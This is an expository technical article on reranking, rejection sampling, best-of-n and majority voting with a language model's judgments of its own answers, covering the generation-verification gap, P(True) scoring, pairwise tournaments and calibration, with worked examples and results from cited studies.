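# Selecting and training on a language model's outputs by its own judgment: reranking, rejection sampling and self-rewarding

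## One model as author and judge: what a selection gain measures

A large language model can write several different answers to the same question and then assess whether each one is right. In selection by self-judgment, the model's assessments decide which answer a user receives or which answers go into the model's next round of training. Developers use this method when they have no answer key, and when human graders or a stronger model would cost too much or do not exist. The method helps only to the extent that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and much of the research on it aims to measure how well the model can do this.

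### Sampling, judging and selecting

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same answer. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often, and one different token early in a solution can lead to another method and another result. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew as many as 10,000 answers per problem this way. The answers one model gives to one prompt form a candidate pool.

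Two numbers describe a pool before anyone judges it. Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one answer drawn at random is right. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a pool of N answers of which c are right, Brown and colleagues estimate coverage by counting the draws of k answers that contain no right one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

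If 4 of 10 answers are right, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain no right answer. The other 30 contain at least one, so coverage for two answers is two thirds, compared with a single-sample accuracy of 40%.

No rule that picks from the pool can score above coverage, since a judge cannot select a right answer that is not there. The headroom is the difference between a baseline and coverage, and estimating it from an average solve rate can make it look larger than it is. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose average solve rate on the competition-mathematics set MATH is 27%. If all problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would cover 96% of them. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

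A researcher makes the model a judge of its own work (a self-judge) by writing a new prompt that contains the question, one answer and an instruction to assess it. The model's assessment is a self-verdict. The shortest instructions ask for a single word. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask for "Correct" or "Incorrect" and use the probability of "Correct" as a score; *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does the same with "True" and "False". Longer prompts ask for a written justification and a mark from 1 to 10, or show two answers and ask for the better one. Song and colleagues' prompts do not tell the model that the answer is its own.

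There are then a few ways to use verdicts to select answers. Reranking sorts the pool by a score instead of by the order or frequency in which the answers appeared. Best-of-n takes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling keeps only the answers that the judge accepts. At answering time, this can mean drawing answers until one passes, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) do in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. In training, it means fine-tuning the model on the answers that passed. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, involves no judge. It groups the pool by final answer and returns the most common one, which works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but much less well for essays.

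Most of these methods predate chatbots. In 2005 Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, used a second model with access to more features to reorder a parser's candidate analyses of a sentence. In machine translation this step is called n-best reranking, and *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes its simplest form as picking the candidate translation with the best estimated quality. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied reranking to mathematical reasoning with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a separate verifier on the labels. Returning the top-ranked of 100 new solutions helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.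 They kept author and verifier separate to prevent overfitting, but noted that one network could in principle do both jobs. The next step was to drop the separate verifier and its labels. P(True), a method that Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, reads the model's confidence in its own answer from the probability of a single token.

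### Why a gain over a random draw is evidence of judgment

Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a question and 4 are right. The same model then judges the answers, accepting 3 of the 4 right ones and 2 of the 6 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A random draw from the whole pool is right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for a random draw from the accepted answers.

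In general, let p be the single-sample accuracy, β the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule gives the accuracy of an accepted answer:

$$r = \frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)\alpha}$$

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same result in terms of odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. Acceptance multiplies the odds by β/α. In the example, β is 3/4 and α is 1/3, so the factor is 2.25 and odds of 4 to 6 become 3 to 2. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the factor is 1 and r equals p, whether that rate is nine tenths or one tenth.

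Most of this research relies on the converse inference. If the accepted answers are right more often than answers drawn at random from the same pool, then β exceeds α, and the verdicts carry information about correctness that drawing a single answer does not use.

A positive gain does not establish that the model checked the arithmetic. One of Song and colleagues' prompts, for example, instructs the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it lacks the phrase "The answer is". A judge that only looked for that phrase would show a gain on any pool where the grading also marks badly formatted answers wrong.

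A gain can also come from selecting easier questions rather than better answers to each question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence depends only on the difficulty of the question, at 0.95 when the question is easy and 0.05 when it is hard. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, but it is useless for choosing among answers to the same question because they all get the same number. If a judge accepts every answer with confidence above 0.5, and the two kinds of question are equally common, accepted answers are right 95% of the time, against 50% overall. This is an apparent gain of 45 points, although the judge has not separated right answers from wrong ones on any question.

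This distortion can affect measures that pool answers across a dataset. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, over the whole dataset, minus the solver's accuracy. Their measure tracked the results of rejection sampling on 144 pairings of solver and judge, and the match improved as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten, so the distortion was probably not large there. Iyengar measured the distortion for one set of software-repair attempts, where a right patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks and 75% of the time within a single task.

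With the same judge, accuracy also depends on how questions are handled when the judge rejects every sample. Iyengar counts them as failures. Under that rule, a judge with the example's acceptance rates gives 30% accuracy with one sample (worse than not judging at all), 45% with two, and close to 60% with ten. Lu and colleagues instead return the last rejected attempt, which gives the original 40% with one sample.

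### Two baselines

Comparing the judge's choice with a random draw shows whether the model has any advantage as a judge. That comparison is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the judge, because a majority vote also beats a random draw on many tasks and needs nothing beyond the samples themselves.

Suppose the four right answers in the pool of 10 all give the number 12. The vote returns 12 if the six wrong answers are all different, but 15 if they all give 15. In the second case, sampling more answers in the same proportions would not correct the vote. A random pick from the judge's accepted answers is right 60% of the time in both cases. So a judge is most useful when the model's errors agree, and nearly redundant when they vary.

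The second baseline is also useful because a self-judge might accept whatever answer the model tends to produce most often. It would then beat a random draw wherever the vote does, and its verdicts would contain information about correctness, but counting the answers would already provide that information.

A fair comparison also counts the computation used for judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the computation for S solutions with V verdicts each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. Ten answers with one full-length verdict each take as much computation as 20 answers, so the judge should be compared with a majority vote among 20. On MATH, a Llama model that they had fine-tuned to judge solutions needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), on questions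 about video, likewise uses the margin over the majority vote to test whether selection is worth the computation.

The literature does not always distinguish gains from voting from gains from a model's own verdicts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with its own majority answer as the reward. It describes the vote's advantage over individual answers as a positive "generation-verification gap", although the model gives no verdict on any answer. Readers who see the term therefore have to check which selection rule was used and what it was compared with.

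### The generation-verification gap

The phrase comes from Song and colleagues, who gave it an exact definition with a random draw as the baseline. Let f(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let the judge assign each answer a weight w(x,y) of zero or more. In rejection sampling the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Reweighting produces a new distribution over answers to the same prompt:

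$$f_w(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)\, w(x,y')}$$

Write J for average accuracy over the prompts of a task. The generation-verification gap is accuracy after reweighting minus accuracy before:

$$\text{gap} = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In the example it is 60% minus 40%, or 20 points. The reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so a judge that merely sorts easy questions from hard ones earns nothing by it. (The formula has no value for a prompt on which every weight is zero, and an experimenter has to settle that case by some convention.)

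For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and correctness divided by the average weight. In the example, 3 answers in 10 are both right and accepted. If correctness and acceptance were independent, the share would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 in 10. The difference of 0.1, divided by the acceptance rate of 0.5, again gives a gap of 0.2. Song and colleagues note that the gap must therefore be positive if weight and correctness correlate positively on every prompt.

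An absolute gap treats strong models harshly. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle ones. For this reason the same paper defines a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gain by the distance to a perfect score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a(x) the accuracy on prompt x before reweighting and a_w(x) the accuracy after it:

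$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{a_w(x) - a(x)}{1 - a(x)}\right]$$

In the example this is 20 points out of a possible 60, or one third. The division is done for each question before averaging, which can change the result. If accuracy on a second question rises from 90% to 95%, its relative gain is one half, and the relative gap over the two questions is about 42%. Dividing the average gain by the average shortfall would instead give 36%, because that method gives less weight to high-accuracy questions.

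Song and colleagues name three conditions for a model to improve by training on its own selections. Its generations must vary in quality, because a pool of identical answers leaves nothing to choose. Its verification must be informative, which is the condition that the gap measures. And the model update must be faithful: the trained model has to reproduce the accuracy of the reweighted distribution to within some small error ε. Together they give a bound on one round of training:

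$$J(f_{\text{new}}) - J(f_{\text{old}}) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

Selecting among a model's answers without training it requires only that the answers vary and that the model's judgments of them are informative. If the model is then fine-tuned on the selected answers, its accuracy can rise by more than the gap measured before any update, just because it learns to put its answers in the format the grader expects. Song and colleagues observed this, and they treat the gap as cleaner evidence about the model's judgment than the change in accuracy after fine-tuning.

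### What a gap of zero leaves open

A positive gap indicates that the verdicts are informative, but they can also be informative when the gap is zero. A zero gap means only that one way of using the verdicts did not help on one set of pools.

A small gap is sometimes due to the pool of answers rather than the judge. If all 10 answers are right, or all 10 are wrong, even a perfect judge produces no gap. Lowering the temperature makes the answers less varied, which can shrink the gap even when the judge is unchanged. The gap also depends on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model as author and as judge. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites both factors in concluding that the gap is not universal. A capable author makes fewer errors, and they are harder to spot.

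A model can also use its judgment before it finishes its first answer. Reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought, often check and revise as they go. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in the newer reasoning models they tested, and they suggest that the models had already done their checking while writing the solution. If they are right, the ability to judge raises single-sample accuracy, and a separate verdict afterwards adds little. The gain measures only what that verdict adds to this particular model's answers, so it can fall while the model gets better at judging.

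The measured gap also depends on the cut-off used to filter answers. If a judge gave every right answer a 9 and every wrong one an 8, best-of-n would find a right answer whenever the pool held one. But a filter that accepted any score of 7 or more would keep the whole pool, and the measured gap would be zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, Song and colleagues measured a gap of −2.25 points with the one-word prompt and a single cut-off for all questions. With the same prompt and a separate cut-off for each question, set from that question's own scores, the gap was +4.68 points.

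## How a model scores its own answers

The same model can look like a good or useless judge depending on how a researcher asks for its verdict. Published methods differ in how much the model writes before judging, whether it reads one answer or two, and whether the software records the verdict as a word or a probability.

| Form of verdict | What the model reads | What it writes | What becomes the score |
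| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "True", or P(True) | The question, one answer, a true-or-false prompt | At most one token | The probability of the token for "True" |
| Written score | The question, one answer, a scale | Usually a short justification, then a number | The number |
| Yes/no after reasoning | The question, one answer, checking instructions | An explanation that ends in a verdict | 1 or 0 |
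| Repeated verdicts | The same judging prompt several times | Several verdicts | Their average or majority |
| Pairwise tournament | The question and two answers | A preference, sometimes with two scores | Wins over several comparisons |

### The probability of "True"

P(True) is the cheapest form, because the model writes no reasoning and the software reads the probability of a single token. Some probability always falls on unrelated tokens. Song and colleagues, who use "Correct" and "Incorrect", remove it by dividing:

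$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Correct})}{P(\text{Correct}) + P(\text{Incorrect})}$$

Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give a score of 0.75. Taubenfeld and colleagues estimate that scoring adds about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of output, while an answer with its reasoning is typically hundreds of tokens long.

The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every service provides. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and looks up the one for option A, "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also tries running the prompt several times and taking the share of runs that return "True", which needs no probabilities.

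*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True). It tested models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, mostly without fine-tuning as assistants. The models answered trivia questions, supplied the missing last word of a passage, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems and wrote Python functions. Each model then received the question again with one of its own answers, labelled as a proposed answer, and chose between "(A) True" and "(B) False".

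On answers that people had written for multiple-choice tests, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1. On the model's own answers, with a fixed prompt and no examples from the task (zero-shot), P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. On arithmetic, nearly all of its answers, including wrong ones, scored above 50%. Right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones, so the scores could help rank answers even where they were unreliable as probabilities.

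One of the two prompt changes that helped was putting 20 judged examples from the same task before the question. This mainly improved calibration and had much less effect on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The other change was to show the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. In the sample prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States, the "brainstormed ideas" are Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. Performance improved markedly on the short-answer tasks and less on code and GSM8K. The improvement may have come partly from counting, since the list shows which answer is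 most common. Kadavath and colleagues noted the resemblance to self-consistency.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also compared overall accuracy with accuracy among answers whose P(True) exceeded 0.5. Accuracy was substantially higher among those answers, and the difference grew with model size. The paper concluded that verification improves faster than generation as models get larger. But the comparison used one random answer per question, so the filter could raise accuracy just by dropping hard questions. The result is better evidence that a model can tell when to abstain than that it can choose among several answers to the same question.

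In a further experiment, models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers, and every judge found smaller models' answers easier to classify. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it is overconfident about them. But the results can be explained without any bias toward a model's own answers, because smaller models make cruder mistakes and the judges had no explicit way to identify their own text.

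### Written scores and reasoned verdicts

A model that writes out its score can reason before giving it. Song and colleagues prompt the model to write a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a correct answer and derivation and 1 means a wrong answer. In their yes/no version, the model writes a similar justification and ends with "correct" or "incorrect".

The scores cluster at the top of the scale. In every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted, 10 was the most common. This limits best-of-n, which can only pick arbitrarily among answers tied for the highest score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a programming benchmark in which the model gave 12 of 16 solutions a perfect 10, though only 4 were right. It selected a brute-force program that passed the examples but ran too slowly on large inputs.

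The probabilities the model assigns to each possible score can break such ties. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses an expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If one answer has a 90% chance of a 10 and a 10% chance of a 9, and another has a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 9, both would most often receive a 10, but their expected scores are 9.9 and 9.6.

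Song and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K with 21 models, none of them fine-tuned as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The table gives the generation-verification gap in percentage points for five of the models. For choice probabilities, which they call multiple choice, the cut-off for each question is the 80th percentile of the scores for that question's answers. Written scores must reach 8, and the tournament runs for five rounds.

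| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Choice probability | Yes/no after reasoning | Score from 1 to 10 | Tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.42 | +4.07 | +1.84 | +3.59 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.61 | +1.79 | +1.69 | +3.16 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.75 | +3.55 | +2.47 | +6.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | +4.57 | +3.37 | +2.09 | +4.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.77 | +3.29 | +2.71 | −0.40 |

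Choice probabilities produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in the table. Reasoned verdicts gained less but had a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model in the study. With Qwen-1.5 7B, filtering by choice probability pushed accuracy on individual questions toward one extreme or the other, while reasoned verdicts raised it slightly on most questions. A developer who cannot measure the gap beforehand therefore has some reason to prefer reasoned verdicts, even though their average gain is often smaller.

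The methods also rated different answers as good. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the correlations between their outputs were generally low, and highest between methods of the same kind. Song and colleagues therefore tried keeping only answers that passed several tests. For Qwen-2 7B, the gap was 4.66 points with choice probability, 2.36 with the yes/no verdict, 1.97 with the written score, and 5.46 when an answer had to pass all three. For Qwen-2 72B, no single method gave a gap above 2.51, while requiring all three gave 3.65.

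The odds rule explains when this should work. The judge in the earlier example multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.25. If a second judge has the same acceptance rates and makes independent errors, requiring both to accept multiplies the odds by about 5.06. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 77%, compared with 60% for one judge. If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, accuracy stays at 60%.

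Stricter filters also reject more right answers. The two independent judges would together pass only 56% of them, compared with 75% for one judge. Combining methods did not help every model. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 4.34 points with choice probability alone but 2.96 with all three methods combined, although each method had a positive gap by itself.

### Asking for the verdict more than once

Averaging repeated verdicts removes the part of the error that varies from call to call. If each of K verdicts has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

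$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four independent verdicts cuts the variance by 75%. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four cuts it by 37.5%, and adding more calls can never cut it by more than half. *LLM-as-an-Improver* averages four evaluations and also cautions that the calls may not be independent.

Song and colleagues measured how much a model's verdicts vary by collecting 64 reasoned yes/no verdicts on each of eight answers per GSM8K question. For the larger models, the variance was close to zero on most answers, so averaging could remove little of it. These models almost always repeated their first verdict on such answers, whether it was right or wrong.

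Taking the majority of several verdicts can make selection worse. If a wrong answer passes a single call 70% of the time, and the calls are independent given that answer, it passes a majority of nine calls 90% of the time. Iyengar measured this effect on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, sending each call to one of eight language models at random. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio between the two rates fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

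On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 answers to choose from, this added 4.8 points of accuracy. The judges in this experiment were separate models. One model asked nine times would probably repeat its verdicts more than eight different models do, so both the benefit and the harm would be smaller.

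### Comparing answers in pairs

A pairwise prompt has the model choose the better of two answers to the same question. In Song and colleagues' tournament, the winner of each pair advances, so each round halves the number of answers. Choosing among 16 answers this way takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but one mistake can eliminate the only right answer. If a right answer beats a wrong one 80% of the time, a lone right answer among 16 wins all four rounds 41% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

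The order of the answers can also affect which one the judge picks. Song and colleagues found that the judge preferred the first answer with an average probability of 0.56 across models and rounds, which they did not consider a serious bias. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which uses one model to write and compare the answers, randomises their order in every comparison.

That system compares each answer with four random others and does not eliminate any after a single loss. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a strength s_i such that

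$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A win against a strong opponent raises an answer's estimated strength more than a win against a weak one, which matters when answers are compared with different opponents. But extra comparisons are not always worth the extra computation. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) compared single elimination with choosing the answer that had the most pairwise wins, and kept single elimination as its default.

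Singh and colleagues have the model score both answers from 1 to 10 in one prompt and weight each win by the difference between the scores. A 10 against a 1 has nine times the weight of a 6 against a 5. Their method first compares every answer with a minimum number of others, then pairs answers with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. On one programming benchmark, the open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% accuracy with this schedule and 72.5% with random pairing.

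Each model scored its own answers from 1 to 10, either in pairs or separately. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct program from 16 candidates 73.3% of the time with paired scores and 66.1% with separate ones. Paired scoring used more judging calls, but it also did better when both methods had the same total number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with paired scores and 33% with separate ones.

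Pairwise comparison also did better than separate scoring on repairs of real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported issues and judged them from the issue description and the patches alone, without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues. Choosing by separate scores resolved 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%, or 15 more issues than separate scores. These gains are larger and more consistent than those of Song and colleagues' tournament, but the two studies differ in models, tasks and tournament design, any of which could be the cause.

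### Self-verdicts as a confidence signal

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a model's verdicts on its own answers to decide whether to trust them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* had five small models choose answers to multiple-choice questions and then give P(True) for their choices. It compared P(True) with confidence signals already available from choosing the answer, which were based on the probability of each option's text, either averaged per token or summed.

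On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the AUC for Qwen-7B was 0.555 with the averaged probability, 0.753 with the summed probability and 0.886 with P(True). If the system abstained often enough to keep its error rate at 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using P(True) and 33% using the summed probability.

The advantage did not hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. For Qwen-7B, P(True) had an AUC of 0.667, compared with 0.742 for the summed probability. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the AUC of P(True) was only 0.363, meaning that it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than the reverse. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained for reasoning, scored about 0.5 or lower on both sets with the default prompt, so training for reasoning did not by itself make the model a good judge of its answers.

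*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA and 50 from AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for the average of ten self-ratings from 0 to 100, and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences are well within the margin of error. On AIME, the software could read a number from the self-ratings in only 3 of the 50 cases, and the ratings hardly varied around an average of 92%.

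Both studies compare answers to different questions, so neither tests whether the model can pick the right answer from several candidates for the same question, as selection requires.

### Why good calibration need not help selection

A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can be perfectly calibrated, as in the earlier example, and it can also look good on a pooled AUC. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to every answer on an easy question and 0.2 to every answer on a hard one, and the model answers these questions correctly 90% and 20% of the time. With ten answers to each question, the pool looks like this:

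| | Right | Wrong | Score for every answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard question | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

Across both questions there are 11 × 9 = 99 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 72 of these pairs, the lower score in 2 and the same score in 25. The pooled AUC is (72 + 12.5)/99, or 0.85, which would normally be considered good discrimination. But within each question every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and best-of-n does no better than a random draw.

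A judge can also be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. If it gave 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, since the scores should be 1 and 0, but picking the highest-scored answer would always give a right one if the pool had any. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with human feedback were badly calibrated on several tests, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. The same adjustment to P(True) would pull every score toward 0.5 without changing the order, so best-of-n would return the same answer.

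Kadavath and colleagues also built a score that works like the judge in the example. They trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". On trivia, the largest model separated questions it usually got right from the others with an AUC of 0.864. P(IK) doesn't depend on the answer, so it is the same for every answer in a pool.

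Taubenfeld and colleagues measure the ability needed for selection with a metric called within-question discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. They compared four scores on nine models and four datasets, with 30 answers per question. The last column of the table shows how many fewer samples a ten-sample vote weighted by each score needed to match an ordinary majority vote.

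| Score | Calibration error after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Written 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for choosing among answers. A score can have a low calibration error even if it hardly varies, since a judge that gave every answer the model's average accuracy would have an error of zero. The third row is the length-adjusted probability with which the model wrote the answer, so it needs no judging prompt. It was better than both written scores for choosing among answers, and P(True), which does ask the model for a judgment, improved on it by only 3.3 points.

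Some evidence suggests that P(True) responds to the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students, who did not know the scores, checked 90 of the answers for signs of poor reasoning. They found such signs in 67% of the answers with low relative confidence and 33% of those with high relative confidence. The signs associated with low confidence were skipped calculations and final answers that were not among the options. A reader can spot both without solving the problem.

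The difference between pooled and within-question discrimination is sometimes small. In Iyengar's software-repair data, which cover 22 attempts at each of 492 issues, the AUC was 0.79 pooled across issues and 0.75 within an issue. The scores came from a separate language model trained to assess patches, so they do not measure self-judgment. They were higher on issues that the repair system solved more often (a correlation of 0.59), which inflated the pooled AUC. Iyengar corrects for this by estimating a separate offset for each issue before predicting how often the top-scoring patch will be right.

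Pairwise comparison needs no such correction, because both answers belong to the same question. But a tournament produces a winner even when all 16 answers are wrong, so a system that should sometimes decline to answer still needs a score it can compare across questions.

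## Counting answers versus judging them

A majority vote uses none of these scores, and it is often hard to beat. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to improve a model's reasoning without training a verifier.

### How a vote finds the most probable answer

The model first reads a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software then samples many solutions (40 per question in Wang and colleagues' main experiments). A parser extracts the final answer from each one, which for arithmetic is the first number after the words "The answer is". The software returns the answer a that occurs most often among the m samples:

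$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if sample i gives answer a and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. The reasoning has no effect on the count, so two solutions that reach 12 by different methods add two votes for 12.

On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline was greedy decoding, meaning a temperature of zero. A model can reach the same answer by many lines of reasoning r, and the total probability of an answer is the sum over all of them:

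$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid x)$$

As the pool grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches this probability. A large vote therefore returns the model's most probable final answer, which greedy decoding can miss. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 40% of the time and always gets 15. It follows each of three other lines 20% of the time and always gets 12, the right answer. Greedy decoding follows the first line and returns 15. A single random sample is right 60% of the time, and a large vote is right almost every time.

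Voting improves accuracy in this example because 12 was already the model's most probable answer. The model has not assessed any solution, so the improvement doesn't show whether it could recognise a right answer on reading it.

### A pool with three right answers

Suppose a pool of ten answers contains three right ones, which all give 12. If the seven wrong answers are all different, 12 wins with three votes. If four of the wrong answers give 15, then 15 wins with four votes. The table adds the judge from the earlier example, which accepts three quarters of right answers and a third of wrong ones.

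| Chance of a right answer | Seven different wrong answers | Four wrong answers agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Random draw | 30% | 30% |
| Random draw from accepted answers | 49% | 49% |

Replacing the vote with this judge would halve accuracy on the first pool.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures agreement among errors as the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. This chance is zero in the first pool and 12/42, or 29%, in the second. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with reasoning mode on and off using the same weights, and drew eight answers per question. Turning reasoning on raised the chance of a match on all five benchmarks at both sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%.

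Reasoning also left fewer questions on which this matters, reducing the average share of questions with fewer than half of the eight answers right from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Sampling more answers makes the outcome of a majority vote more certain, whether that outcome is right or wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The largest drop on a single question was 47 percentage points, and a few questions gained as much as 66. The 56.6% figure overstates the harm because it includes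 questions that the model almost never answered correctly, where voting removed only a tiny chance of success.

### Votes weighted by self-scores

A weighted vote adds up the judge's scores for each answer instead of counting how often the answer appears. In the pool where four wrong answers agree, suppose the judge gives each right answer 0.8 and each 15 a score of 0.5. The totals are 2.4 for 12 and 2.0 for 15, so the right answer wins. If the judge instead gives each 15 a score of 0.65, their total is 2.6 and 15 wins, as it does in a plain count. The judge has to score the right answers more than a third higher than the wrong ones on average to overcome four votes against three.

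Taubenfeld and colleagues control the influence of the scores with a temperature T, giving an answer with confidence c a weight proportional to

$$\exp(c/T)$$

At a very high T, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is a plain vote. As T approaches zero, only the highest score counts, so the rule becomes best-of-n. *Compare to Correct* treats confidence filtering as part of the same family, since dropping an answer is the same as giving it zero weight.

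With P(True) as the confidence score, the weighted vote was 1.6% more accurate than the plain vote with five samples and 1.1% more accurate with ten. These are relative gains, so for a model at 70% accuracy, the gain with ten samples is less than one percentage point. The 46% saving in samples comes from the same experiment. It looks much larger than the accuracy gains because a plain vote improves slowly with more samples and can need many more to match even a small gain. The method also needs some labelled questions to choose T. Without the rescaling, the saving falls to 32%.

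Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of the whole solution did slightly worse on GSM8K than a plain vote (74.1% compared with 74.4%). The model gave nearly the same probability to every solution, so the weights hardly differed.

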